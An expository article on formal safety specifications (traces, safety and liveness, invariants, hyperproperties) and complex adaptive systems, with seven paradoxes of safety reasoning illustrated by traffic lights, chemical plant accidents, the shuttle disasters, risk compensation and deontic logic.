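# Formal specification of safety in complex adaptive systems

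## What a safety specification is, and what makes a system complex and adaptive

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must never do, or of how improbable a particular harm must be. Computer scientists developed the basic concepts in the 1970s and 1980s for programs in which several processes run at once. People who study road traffic, banking, fisheries and artificial intelligence have since written specifications for complex adaptive systems, in which many parts change their behaviour in response to one another and to the rules that a designer or regulator imposes. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed mathematical statement can capture safety in such a system.

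### States, traces and specifications

Two roads cross, one running north and one running east, and each has a light that shows red or green. A controller records which road has the turn. A state is a complete description of this system at one moment: the colour of each light and which road has the turn. The system has eight possible states.

The controller follows two rules. A red light may turn green if its road has the turn. A green light may turn red, and in the same step the turn passes to the other road. The controller may also leave everything as it is for a while. At the start, both lights are red and the north road has the turn.

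A trace is one complete run of the system, written as a sequence of states. One trace of the lights begins like this:

(red, red, north) → (green, red, north) → (red, red, east) → (red, green, east) → (red, red, north) → …

Traces are infinite. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a program that stops by repeating its last state forever, and the same method can represent a power cut that freezes the lights. A trace also doesn't record how long each state lasts. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport points out in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) that one state might last a microsecond and the next a day.

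A specification divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable. The specification "the two lights are never both green" accepts every trace in which no state has two green lights. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of traces, and a system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property requires something not to happen, while a liveness property requires something to happen. For traffic lights, "never both green" is a safety property, and "each light turns green again and again" is a liveness property.

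Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise by defining safety in terms of bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace that violates the specification however the trace continues. For example, once both lights have been green at the same time, nothing the controller does later can make the trace acceptable.

- A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning such that no trace with that beginning belongs to P.
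- A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that belongs to P.

An observer can therefore catch a breach of safety at a definite point, but cannot catch a breach of liveness in any finite time, because however long the east light has been red, it may still turn green. If the property has a deadline and the state includes a clock, it becomes a safety property. For example, "the east light turns green within two minutes of turning red" is a safety property because a bad prefix is complete once the two minutes run out with the light still red.

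Liveness properties are useful even though they set no deadline. Lamport concedes that a program that must eventually finish might take a billion years, but he points out that proving a program finishes at all is easier than proving it finishes by a given time, and that a program that never finishes misses every deadline. Liveness also rules out systems that are safe only because they do nothing. Lights that stay red for ever satisfy "never both green", but they let nobody cross the junction.

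Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The east light stays red until the north light has turned green, and the north light does turn green" has a safety part (the east light is never green before the north light has been) and a liveness part (the north light eventually turns green). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is equivalent to a safety property and a liveness property taken together.

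To prove this, take any property P. Let the safety part contain every trace that has no bad prefix for P, and let the liveness part contain every trace in P plus every trace that has a bad prefix. Only the traces in P belong to both parts. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite prefix either has a continuation in P or is a bad prefix, in which case all its continuations belong to the liveness part.

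### Invariants

There are infinitely many traces, so checking each one cannot show that the lights are safe. The usual method relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The proof is by induction and has two parts. The condition must hold in the starting state, and every step the rules allow from a state where it holds must lead to another state where it holds.

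The obvious condition, "not both green", holds at the start but fails the check on steps. In the state (green, red, east), the lights are not both green, but the east road has the turn, so the rules allow the east light to turn green as well. The lights never reach (green, red, east), but "not both green" is too weak to exclude it.

A stronger condition works: any green light belongs to the road that has the turn.

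At the start both lights are red, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds in some state and the north light turns green. The rules allow this only if the north road has the turn. The east light must then be red, since by the condition it can be green only when the east road has the turn. After the step, north is the only green light and north has the turn, so the condition still holds. Suppose instead that the north light turns from green to red. By the condition north had the turn, so east was red. After the step both lights are red, and the condition holds whichever road has the turn. The same reasoning applies to the east light, and a step that changes nothing preserves the condition. The condition is therefore true in every state of every trace. Since the turn cannot belong to both roads at once, the lights are never both green.

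Lamport calls a condition that passes both checks an inductive invariant. He notes that every condition that is always true follows from some inductive invariant, though finding one takes practice. For eight states, the effort is hardly worthwhile, because a computer can list the four that the lights can reach. Induction has an obvious advantage for fifty lights, which have more than 10¹⁵ patterns of colour.

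When a system has several active parts, the proof needs a further check. Lamport's 1977 example was a buffer of limited size, with one process adding messages and another removing them. He proved that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. He first checked each process by itself, but this was not sufficient because the other process might falsify a condition that was true when the first reached a given point. So he also showed that no step of either process could falsify a condition the other relied on. He kept this manageable by checking only the steps that could affect the condition in question, which is much easier when all the steps are known.

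### What no single trace can show

Suppose the city sets a weaker requirement, that the probability of both lights being green at once at any time during a year must be below one in a million. A single trace cannot show whether the lights comply, because the limit applies to the probabilities of all the traces taken together. A trace in which both lights turn green might be the rare case that the limit permits, and lights that violate the limit can still go a year without it happening.

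Requirements that compare runs cannot be checked from a single run. Suppose traffic lights must treat all makes of car alike. Testing this means comparing two runs that differ only in the make of the cars, to see whether the lights behave the same way in both. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives an example from robotics. One run is enough to show that a robot reached its destination, but whether it took the shortest route depends on the other runs that would also have got it there.

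In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave the name "hyperproperty" to a requirement on the set T of all traces that a system can produce. An ordinary property P is a set of traces, and the system satisfies it if T is contained in P, which one can check trace by trace. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T is a member of H. For example, "in each run the mean response time is below one second" is a property of traces, but "over all runs the mean response time is below one second" is a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. Clarkson and Schneider include probability in the same framework by recording in the states how likely each next step is.

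If a system satisfies a property of traces, any system with only some of its traces satisfies it too, so a designer can safely restrict what the system does. But restricting a system can make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the program is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret every time.

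A tester can run a program thousands of times, but a regulator watching a country's banks sees only one history. If the regulator's limit is a probability, that history alone cannot prove that anyone has broken the limit.

### Three separate questions

A proof that the lights are never both green answers one question and leaves two others open.

A proof that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is the right one. Traffic lights proved never to be green in both directions could still let the east light turn green a thousandth of a second after the north light turns red, with cars still in the middle of the junction. Mathematics is of limited help in choosing the specification, because people have to decide what counts as harm before anyone can prove its absence. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that even their general definition of safety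 was correct, because "bad things" is not a well-defined concept.

The proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. In the model, a lamp shows whatever colour the controller has recorded, but in reality a short circuit can light both green lamps even though the controller has not recorded both as green. All models leave things out. Lamport compares them to the astronomer's model of a planet as a point mass, which is useful for plotting a spacecraft's course but useless for forecasting the planet's weather. He also insists that designers write down what a program assumes about its environment, because unexpected behaviour there is a serious source of errors.

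**Does the modelled system meet the specification?** Answering this is called verification, and the induction above is an example. Mathematics can settle only this one of the three questions, and not always. For some systems, such as those that control access rights in computers, no general procedure can decide it. Researchers working on what they call guaranteed safe AI build on the same separation, with a world model, a specification and a proof as distinct components.

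A system can therefore be unsafe even if its safety proof is sound. The meaning of "provably safe" depends on which specification the system was proved to satisfy and on the assumptions about the world used in the proof.

### Complex adaptive systems

The American computer scientist John Holland did most to popularise the term "complex adaptive system". *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines these as systems with many components that adapt or learn as they interact. Holland (1993) gives economies, ecosystems, immune systems and the central nervous system as examples. In each, many diverse agents act without central direction, and their aggregate behaviour is of interest in its own right. Holland attributes to such systems "coherence under change, via conditional action and anticipation", and suspects that they have lever points where a small input produces a large effect,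 in a passage from his 1995 book quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order* (2014).

Anticipation matters most for safety. The agents have internal models of what will happen and act on them. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems*, a summary of Holland's earlier work, gives the example of oil prices rising because people expect a shortage, whether or not the shortage comes.

By this definition, the two lights and their controller are neither complex nor adaptive, because they have few parts and their rules never change. A system that also includes the drivers is complex and adaptive.

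Holland thought that existing mathematics was poorly suited to such systems. *Complex Adaptive Systems* repeats his objection to methods that rely on convergence and fixed points, that is, on a system settling down, when these systems keep adapting to an environment that is always new. The objection does not apply directly to invariants, because a proof by induction works just as well for a system that never settles. But the induction needs a complete account of the steps that the system can take. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), an article on Holland's legacy, describes adaptation as an open-ended process in which agents continually change what they do. If agents can acquire steps missing from that account, the check on steps is incomplete.

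The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that deep learning systems are complex adaptive systems in Holland's sense. These systems are neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting very large numbers of internal weights. The weights and layers are interacting components that develop together during training. Steinhardt pointed to emergence, since larger networks show new kinds of behaviour that are hard to trace to particular components, and to feedback loops, in which the parts keep influencing one another. He concluded that the standard engineering remedies of reliability, modularity and redundancy are insufficient. Redundancy is useful in a bridge, for instance, but several copies of one function make a network harder to understand.

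Steinhardt gives two replies to the objection that a neuron in a network is not an agent in the way that a driver or a firm is. First, groups of neurons might come to act as agents within the network, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist attempts to remove it. Second, whatever the network is like inside, it becomes part of a larger adaptive system when people use it, because users look for ways around its safeguards, and firms and other AI systems adjust to it.

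The second part of the reply is much stronger than the first because it relies only on the observation that people respond to a network, not on a theory of what happens inside it. The first part depends on an analogy with the brain, and Steinhardt himself wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks. One could also object that his wider claim, that complex systems are hard to control, is partly true by definition if "complex" just means hard to understand. His examples mostly describe a single intervention that went wrong, such as a new highway that attracted enough drivers to fill it, so they are weaker evidence about what a patient regulator could achieve over many attempts.

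### What happens when the drivers learn

If the designers of the junction notice that cars get caught in the middle, they might add a two-second pause when both lights are red, and at first this would work.

But drivers waiting on the east road can see the north light turn red. After a few weeks they learn that their own light turns green two seconds later, and some of them set off early. Drivers on the north road also learn about the pause and treat it as extra time to get across. Two cars collide in the intersection while both lights are red. Every trace still satisfies "never both green", and the proof contains no mistake. The specification protected people only as long as drivers waited for green, and the drivers' habits changed in response to the lights. Lengthening the pause to four seconds may help until drivers learn the new interval.

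A better specification would require that cars from crossing roads are never in the junction at the same time. The state must then include the cars, and the world model must cover what drivers do. If the model allows drivers to do anything, no set of lights can meet the specification, because a driver can always ignore a red light. The designers can complete the proof by assuming that drivers wait for green, but that assumption will be false within weeks. They might instead model how drivers learn, which is more promising, though what drivers learn depends on how the lights behave, including any change the designers make because of their proof.

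Some researchers conclude that people should design systems so that proof remains possible. Lamport argues that testing a concurrent program covers only a tiny fraction of its possible runs, and that a program that has worked for years can start to fail after a small change in its surroundings. The only way he found to be sure of an algorithm was to prove it correct. He was writing about programs whose every step a designer had written down, not about AI. At the junction, his approach would favour barriers that physically keep cars out over lights that drivers can second-guess. Other researchers hold that safety in an adaptive system consists of continual adjustment, and that no fixed statement captures it. The online textbook AI Safety Book takes this view of AI safety, which it says is not a "mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all" and will probably need continuing effort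 and strategies that change with circumstances. The two views are partly compatible, since a designer who has proved something about today's junction can still go back and watch the drivers. They disagree about whether anyone can limit what the adaptive parts can do tightly enough for a proof to stay true while those parts go on learning.

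## Seven paradoxes in informal reasoning about safety

The designers of the junction added a pause to protect drivers, and the pause helped to cause a collision. Informal reasoning about safety produces many puzzles like this, in which following a sensible principle is dangerous. Seven of them recur in engineering, economics and philosophy. Writing the principle out exactly sometimes removes the puzzle by showing that one word covered two different requirements. In other cases it only identifies a measurement that nobody has made or a choice that people still have to make.

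### Doing nothing is the safest course

The rule "if in doubt, touch nothing" sounds safe but can cause an accident. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. Engineers had programmed the computer to leave every control where it was and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air.

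"Doing nothing" can mean that the controller sends no new commands or that the system does not change. For traffic lights these are the same, but a chemical reaction continues without new commands. Suppose the reaction heats a reactor by 5 degrees a minute and a constant trickle of cooling water lowers the temperature by 2. If the reactor starts 30 degrees below its limit and the controller sends no new commands, it reaches the limit in ten minutes. Sending no new commands is therefore safe only in states from which the system will stay safe without them.

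Engineers already distinguish fail-silent designs, which reach a safe state by cutting out the failing components, from fail-operational designs, which reach one while keeping the original function (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019, *Assurance of System Safety*). A faulty warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft's flight controls have to keep working.

An organization can also avoid accidents by giving up the activity altogether. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that an agency that always put safety first would never launch a spacecraft. Such an agency would be safe but useless, like traffic lights that always stay red. Adding a requirement to launch resolves the paradox, although mathematics alone cannot determine how much risk a launch is worth.

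### Every part is reliable and the whole is unsafe

Nothing in the English reactor broke before it overheated, and the sensor, alarm and computer all worked as specified. The Mars Polar Lander was most likely lost in 1999 for a similar reason. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected, but its software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines.

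Leveson defines the reliability of a part as the probability that it satisfies its own specification over time and under given conditions. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the specifications of the parts, written as sets of traces of the whole plant, and let P be the safety property that the plant needs. If every part works, each trace of the plant belongs to all of P₁, …, Pₙ. The plant is safe if every such trace also belongs to P:

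P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ⊆ P

Testing the parts one at a time shows that each meets its own Pᵢ, but it does not establish this inclusion. At the reactor the inclusion was false, since the trace "add catalyst, receive the low-oil signal, freeze the controls" satisfied every part's specification and violated the plant's. For the same reason, Leveson regards any statement about the safety of a valve as meaningless unless the plant is specified. A theorem on the combined capabilities of AI agents also implies that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole.

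Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Designers, managers and regulators impose constraints on the system's behaviour, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce those constraints. *System safety engineering* (2014), an introduction to Leveson's work, gives an example of a constraint from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984: methyl isocyanate must never come into contact with water. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson explains how control goes wrong. A controller, which may be a program, an operator or a manager, chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the plant's current state. Feedback keeps this model up to date. If the feedback is late, missing or false, the controller can take a dangerous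 action that would have been correct if its model were accurate.

STAMP's constraints are usually written as ordinary sentences. Chen and Motet (2009), in *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata*, formalized one for the English reactor. An automaton is a set of states with labelled steps between them. The steps in theirs are opening the catalyst (c), opening the water (w), receiving the low-oil signal (l), sounding the alarm (a) and ending operations (e). In normal operation it alternates c and w. It also allows the fatal sequence c, w, c, l, a, e, in which the signal arrives after the catalyst is opened but before the water is.

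Chen and Motet then wrote a second automaton for the constraint that opening the catalyst must be followed by opening the water. It reads the names of the first automaton's steps instead of the actions, because the low-oil signal is harmless at one point of the cycle and disastrous at another. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and a step can occur only if both allow it. By construction, its traces are exactly those of the first automaton that obey the constraint. This rules out the fatal sequence, because the combined system can no longer respond to the low-oil signal between opening the catalyst and opening the water.

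The construction is correct but explains less of the accident than it seems to. Their definition requires an automaton to accept every input in every state, but the combined automaton does not accept the low-oil signal in some states. *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) repeats the construction with automata that need not accept every input, which fixes the mathematical problem. But oil can leak at any time, so a real controller would have to store the low-oil signal until the water valve had opened, and the model has no clock to represent how long that takes. The model also treats opening the water valve as a single event, but at the real reactor water was already flowing, only too slowly, so a trace of the real accident could arguably satisfy the constraint.

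Exactness removes the logical paradox but leaves the harder job of finding P, which Chen and Motet put outside the scope of their work. Leveson's book chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* predicts that expert reviewers, not formal proofs, will find most safety-related errors in specifications. There is some evidence that STAMP helps reviewers look for them. Leveson (2026) describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant between a hazard analysis based on STAMP and HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, which works through possible deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve function that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STAMP team found the omission with less than half the people and time, without knowing about the fire. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who reports it, invented STAMP.

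### Added protection raises the danger

In 1966 part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. At Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014, operators were warming a reactor after maintenance when an unforeseen reaction began to produce gas. The plant burned off waste gas in a flare, but when liquid rose too high in a nearby vessel, an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

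In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads to others before anyone can react. A new safeguard makes such a system more complex because it adds another part. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh adds ten more. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems of this kind if their accidents would be catastrophic.

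Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's examples but reject his conclusion. They think his argument works against redundancy (adding backups), but that he overlooks better remedies that make a system simpler, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They also note that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. Some researchers had cited air traffic control as a complex system with an excellent record. Dulac and colleagues reply that its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. I think they are largely right about the engineering, but they concede to Perrow that tight coupling is the danger.

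The political scientist Scott Sagan examined backups more closely in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear plants. The usual argument for backups assumes that failures are independent, so that if two brake circuits each fail one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. Sagan's counterexample is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces it.

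Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in a hundred, far more often than real engines do, and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With n engines, each with failure probability p, the probability of losing all the engines is 1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ. The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last term gives the chance that all of them fail in the ordinary way.

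| Engines | Chance of losing all, if failures are independent | Chance of losing all, if 40% of failures destroy the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 84 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 63 |

A second engine makes the aircraft slightly safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

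People add further complications because, unlike engines, they know about their backups. Sagan argues that guards may shirk because they expect a colleague to act, and that managers may take bigger risks because they trust the backup. He interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their objection to launching in freezing weather after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal, or O-ring, backed up the first, but the cold had stiffened both.

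These arguments show that extra protection can backfire, but not that it usually does. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replies that they prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found that infiltrators among the new recruits could reduce security. However, an earlier version of the model, which Ghaffarzadegan sets out in full, assumes that the chance of infiltration rises as the force outgrows its supervisors. The simulation confirms that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it cannot show how often the effect occurs.

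Protection can also change how much risk people take. Leonard Evans's textbook chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an early claim that better brakes do not make driving safer, because drivers learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found evidence that American drivers took more risks after safety regulation began.

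An exact statement has to separate harm per trip from total harm. If people make N trips with an average harm of h per trip, total harm is Nh. Suppose a safety device halves h and people respond by making three times as many trips. Total harm then rises to 3N × h/2 = 1.5Nh. Halving h reduces total harm only if people make fewer than twice as many trips. A passenger cares mostly about h, while a pedestrian who lives beside the road cares about Nh. The extra trips also benefit the people who make them.

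However exact the specification, only observation can settle how strongly people respond to safety measures. According to Robertson's (1977) summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) also found some offsetting but judged that the engineering gains were much larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

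Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests had found some offsetting, but with aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers behaved. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. This is weak evidence about commuters, because racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to turn safety into speed. On ordinary roads, offsetting is most plausibly partial. Banks subject to a limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of their likely losses, also adjust to the measure meant to restrain them.

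### Every change is acceptable and the sequence is not

Before the Bhopal disaster, the plant's managers had switched off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. Leveson (2004) says that no single decision removed the margin of safety, and that by December 1984 almost any slight error would have caused a major accident. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom she quotes, explained this as migration, in which everyone looks for cheaper and easier ways to work and competition pushes the organisation towards the boundary of safe behaviour. Sidney Dekker adds in *Drift into Failure* (2011) that the steps are small and look normal to those who take them, and that the same adjustments usually make the organisation successful.

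The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a gradual slide of this kind behind both shuttle disasters. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on flights before Challenger, and foam had struck shuttles long before it destroyed Columbia in 2003. Engineers sealed the O-ring joint with heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

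Increases in risk compound like interest. Suppose a plant's yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 100,000, and a reviewer approves any change that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. Fifty changes that all meet this rule can multiply the risk by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which raises it to about 1 in 850.

The reviewer enforced the specification "no change raises the risk by more than 10%", but not the separate specification "the risk never exceeds 1 in 50,000". The limit of 1 in 50,000 fails the step check for an invariant, because the rule allows a single change to take the risk from just below the limit to just above it. A better rule is to compare each proposal with the original plant. If the risk may at most double, the reviewer can approve seven changes of 10%, which multiply the risk by 1.95, but must refuse the eighth.

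This removes the paradox in principle, if someone can measure the risk. Detecting a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000 would take roughly 40 million plant-years, with 440 expected disasters instead of 400. The reviewer therefore depends on estimates, which usually come from the people proposing the change.

Leveson proposes instead to monitor the assumptions behind the safety analysis, which are often easier to check than the risk. At Moerdijk, tests had once shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. A rule requiring a new test after any change to the catalyst would have caught this without any estimate of probability. Leveson's approach works only for assumptions that somebody has written down.

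### Prevention that works looks unnecessary

Early risk analyses for the Apollo programme predicted that many astronauts would die. NASA's engineers worked obsessively to reduce the risks, and the Moon landings succeeded. Afterwards the predictions looked much too pessimistic, which encouraged the shuttle's designers to accept a craft that sat beside its fuel tanks and gave its crew no means of escape.

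A preventive measure has an effect equal to the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Only one of the two ever takes place. Suppose that a plant installs a protective system and then has no accident for ten years. Three hypotheses might explain the record:

- The danger was real and the system works. The yearly risk fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, and the chance of ten quiet years was 0.998¹⁰, or 98%.
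- The danger was real and the system is useless. The risk stayed at 1 in 50, and the chance was 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.
- The danger was never serious. The risk was 1 in 500 all along, and the chance was again 98%.

Ten years without an accident are slight evidence against the possibility that a plant is dangerous and its safety system is useless. But we cannot tell from this record whether the system works or was never needed, because the record is equally likely in either case. This would be true even after a hundred years. People who want to cut the safety budget and people who want to defend it can therefore cite the same record.

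The claim that a protective system prevents accidents compares runs with the system to runs without it, so one run cannot establish it. Stating the claim exactly doesn't resolve this paradox, but it does show an investigator where to look for evidence. Plants that lack the system but are otherwise similar give some idea of what would have happened without it. Near misses are also evidence. Before the accident at Moerdijk, the changed catalyst had caused incidents at other Shell installations, where only special conditions had prevented explosions. A count of explosions would have missed these incidents, which already showed that the chemistry was dangerous.

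### Suppressing small failures stores up large ones

In 1935 the US Forest Service set a goal of controlling every forest fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Small fires had regularly cleared dead wood from many dry forests in the American West. Without them the wood accumulated, and some later fires were much larger. (Forests that naturally burn rarely and fiercely have a different history.) Levees can have a similar effect. They hold back ordinary floods, so people build houses behind them, and a flood that comes over the top then destroys more.

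Whether fire suppression is a mistake depends on how many years of damage one counts. Suppose that a forest gains one unit of fuel a year, and that each fire burns all the accumulated fuel and does damage equal to one tenth of the square of the fuel burned. If foresters let fires burn, one occurs every ten years and does 10 units of damage. If they suppress fires, nothing burns until a fire escapes in year 50 and does 250 units of damage, after which the cycle starts again.

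| Years counted | Total damage if small fires burn | Total damage with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 49 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 99 | 90 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |

For 49 years, suppression has the better record. The result also depends on how steeply damage grows with fuel. If damage equaled fuel, the fire in year 50 would do 50 units of damage, and total damage would never be higher with suppression than without it. The saying about small failures is therefore false as a general law, and holds only when the large failure is worse than the sum of the small ones it replaces.

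Even over the full 50 years, people who care less about distant losses can prefer suppression. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the present value of the losses is 22 with small fires and 57 with suppression. At 7%, it is about 10 with small fires and about 8.5 with suppression, so suppression looks slightly better. Neither the discount rate nor the number of years can be derived from a theorem.

A specification can avoid part of the difficulty by limiting the fuel as well as the damage. The requirement "no year's damage exceeds 20" first fails in year 50, when the forest is already burning. The requirement "the fuel never exceeds 14 units" fails in year 15, which leaves 35 years for deliberate burning or thinning. Keeping the fuel within that limit also keeps the damage from any fire below 20. The viability kernel generalises the idea of staying in states from which recovery is still possible.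 Behind a levee, what accumulates is houses, so the corresponding limit restricts where people may live, and they may not accept it.

### Rules for the time after a breach

Safety rules have to cover cases where someone has already broken a safety rule, but such rules are surprisingly hard to write in logic. People sometimes object to planning for a breach, arguing that a safe system will never have one. The Moerdijk plant had three remote-controlled valves for containing a release, but after the explosion nobody could operate them remotely, and the fire kept staff from reaching them by hand.

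The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

A chemical plant has rules of the same form. Let g stand for "no gas leaks" and t for "the siren stays silent". Standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of obligation, writes O(A) for "A ought to be the case", and ¬A for "not A". An "if–then" statement, A → B, counts as false only when A is true and B is false. Chisholm's statements become:

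1. O(g): gas ought not to leak.
2. O(g → t): it ought to be that if no gas leaks, the siren stays silent.
3. ¬g → O(¬t): if gas leaks, the siren ought to sound.
4. ¬g: gas leaks.

In this logic, O(A → B) and O(A) together imply O(B). Statements 1 and 2 therefore give O(t), meaning the siren ought to stay silent. Statements 3 and 4 give O(¬t), meaning the siren ought to sound. O(t) and O(¬t) cannot both be true in this logic, so the four sensible statements lead to a contradiction.

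Rewriting the second or third statement to remove the contradiction makes that statement redundant. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first. When something ought to be true, so ought its logical consequences, and "no gas leaks" implies "if gas leaks, the siren sounds", because an "if–then" statement with a false first half counts as true. For the same reason, it implies "if gas leaks, the siren stays silent", so both would be obligatory. If instead the second statement becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fourth, because gas has leaked and its first half is therefore false.

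The trouble arises because the logic defines something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Gas never leaks in an ideal world, so ideal worlds provide no guidance about leaks.

Specifications written as sets of traces have a similar problem. Let P₁ be "gas never leaks" and P₂ be "after any leak, the siren sounds within ten seconds". The two are consistent, but every trace without a leak satisfies P₂ automatically, so requiring both is the same as requiring P₁ alone. Once gas has leaked, the combined specification rejects every continuation, whether or not the siren sounds. Engineers have to keep P₁ and P₂ as separate requirements and rank a trace that breaks only P₁ above one that breaks both.

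Bengt Hansson's conditional deontic logic of 1969 follows this approach by ranking possible worlds from best to worst. O(B | A) means that B is true in the best worlds where A is true. For the plant, a suitable ranking puts no leak and no siren first, then no leak with a siren, then a leak with a siren, and last a leak with no siren. All of Chisholm's statements can then be true together. Logic doesn't supply the ranking, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether releasing some gas on purpose is better than risking an explosion.

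### The resilience view and a reply

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of resilience engineering, argue that lists of forbidden events are the wrong basis for safety. Hollnagel contrasts Safety-I, which tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, with Safety-II, which tries to make as many things as possible go right. Woods emphasises a system's capacity to stretch when events exceed what its designers planned for.

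Their case is strongest when it starts from how people actually work. Any written rule covers only the situations its writers imagined, and a complex system keeps producing others. Operators handle these every day by adjusting, improvising and sometimes ignoring instructions. Leveson's own 2004 paper supplies good evidence for this, since workers can put pressure on management by "working to rule" because following every instruction exactly may bring a plant to a standstill. Studies of nuclear operators also found that departures from the rules were often rational given the workload and the time available. Investigators who respond to each accident by forbidding the departure that preceded it may remove the flexibility that prevented many unrecorded accidents. The physician Richard Cook made the related point, in an essay reproduced by Farnam Street, that layers of defence, including people's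 training and knowledge, normally succeed, and that catastrophe needs several small failures to combine.

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears almost no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. More importantly, she distinguishes constraints from procedures. A procedure prescribes each action, while a constraint such as "keep the pressure below this value" rules out a region of states and leaves operators free to adapt everywhere else. Leveson accepts that people and organisations will always adapt. In STAMP, safety is the continuous task of keeping those adaptations within bounds and changing the controls when they no longer do this.

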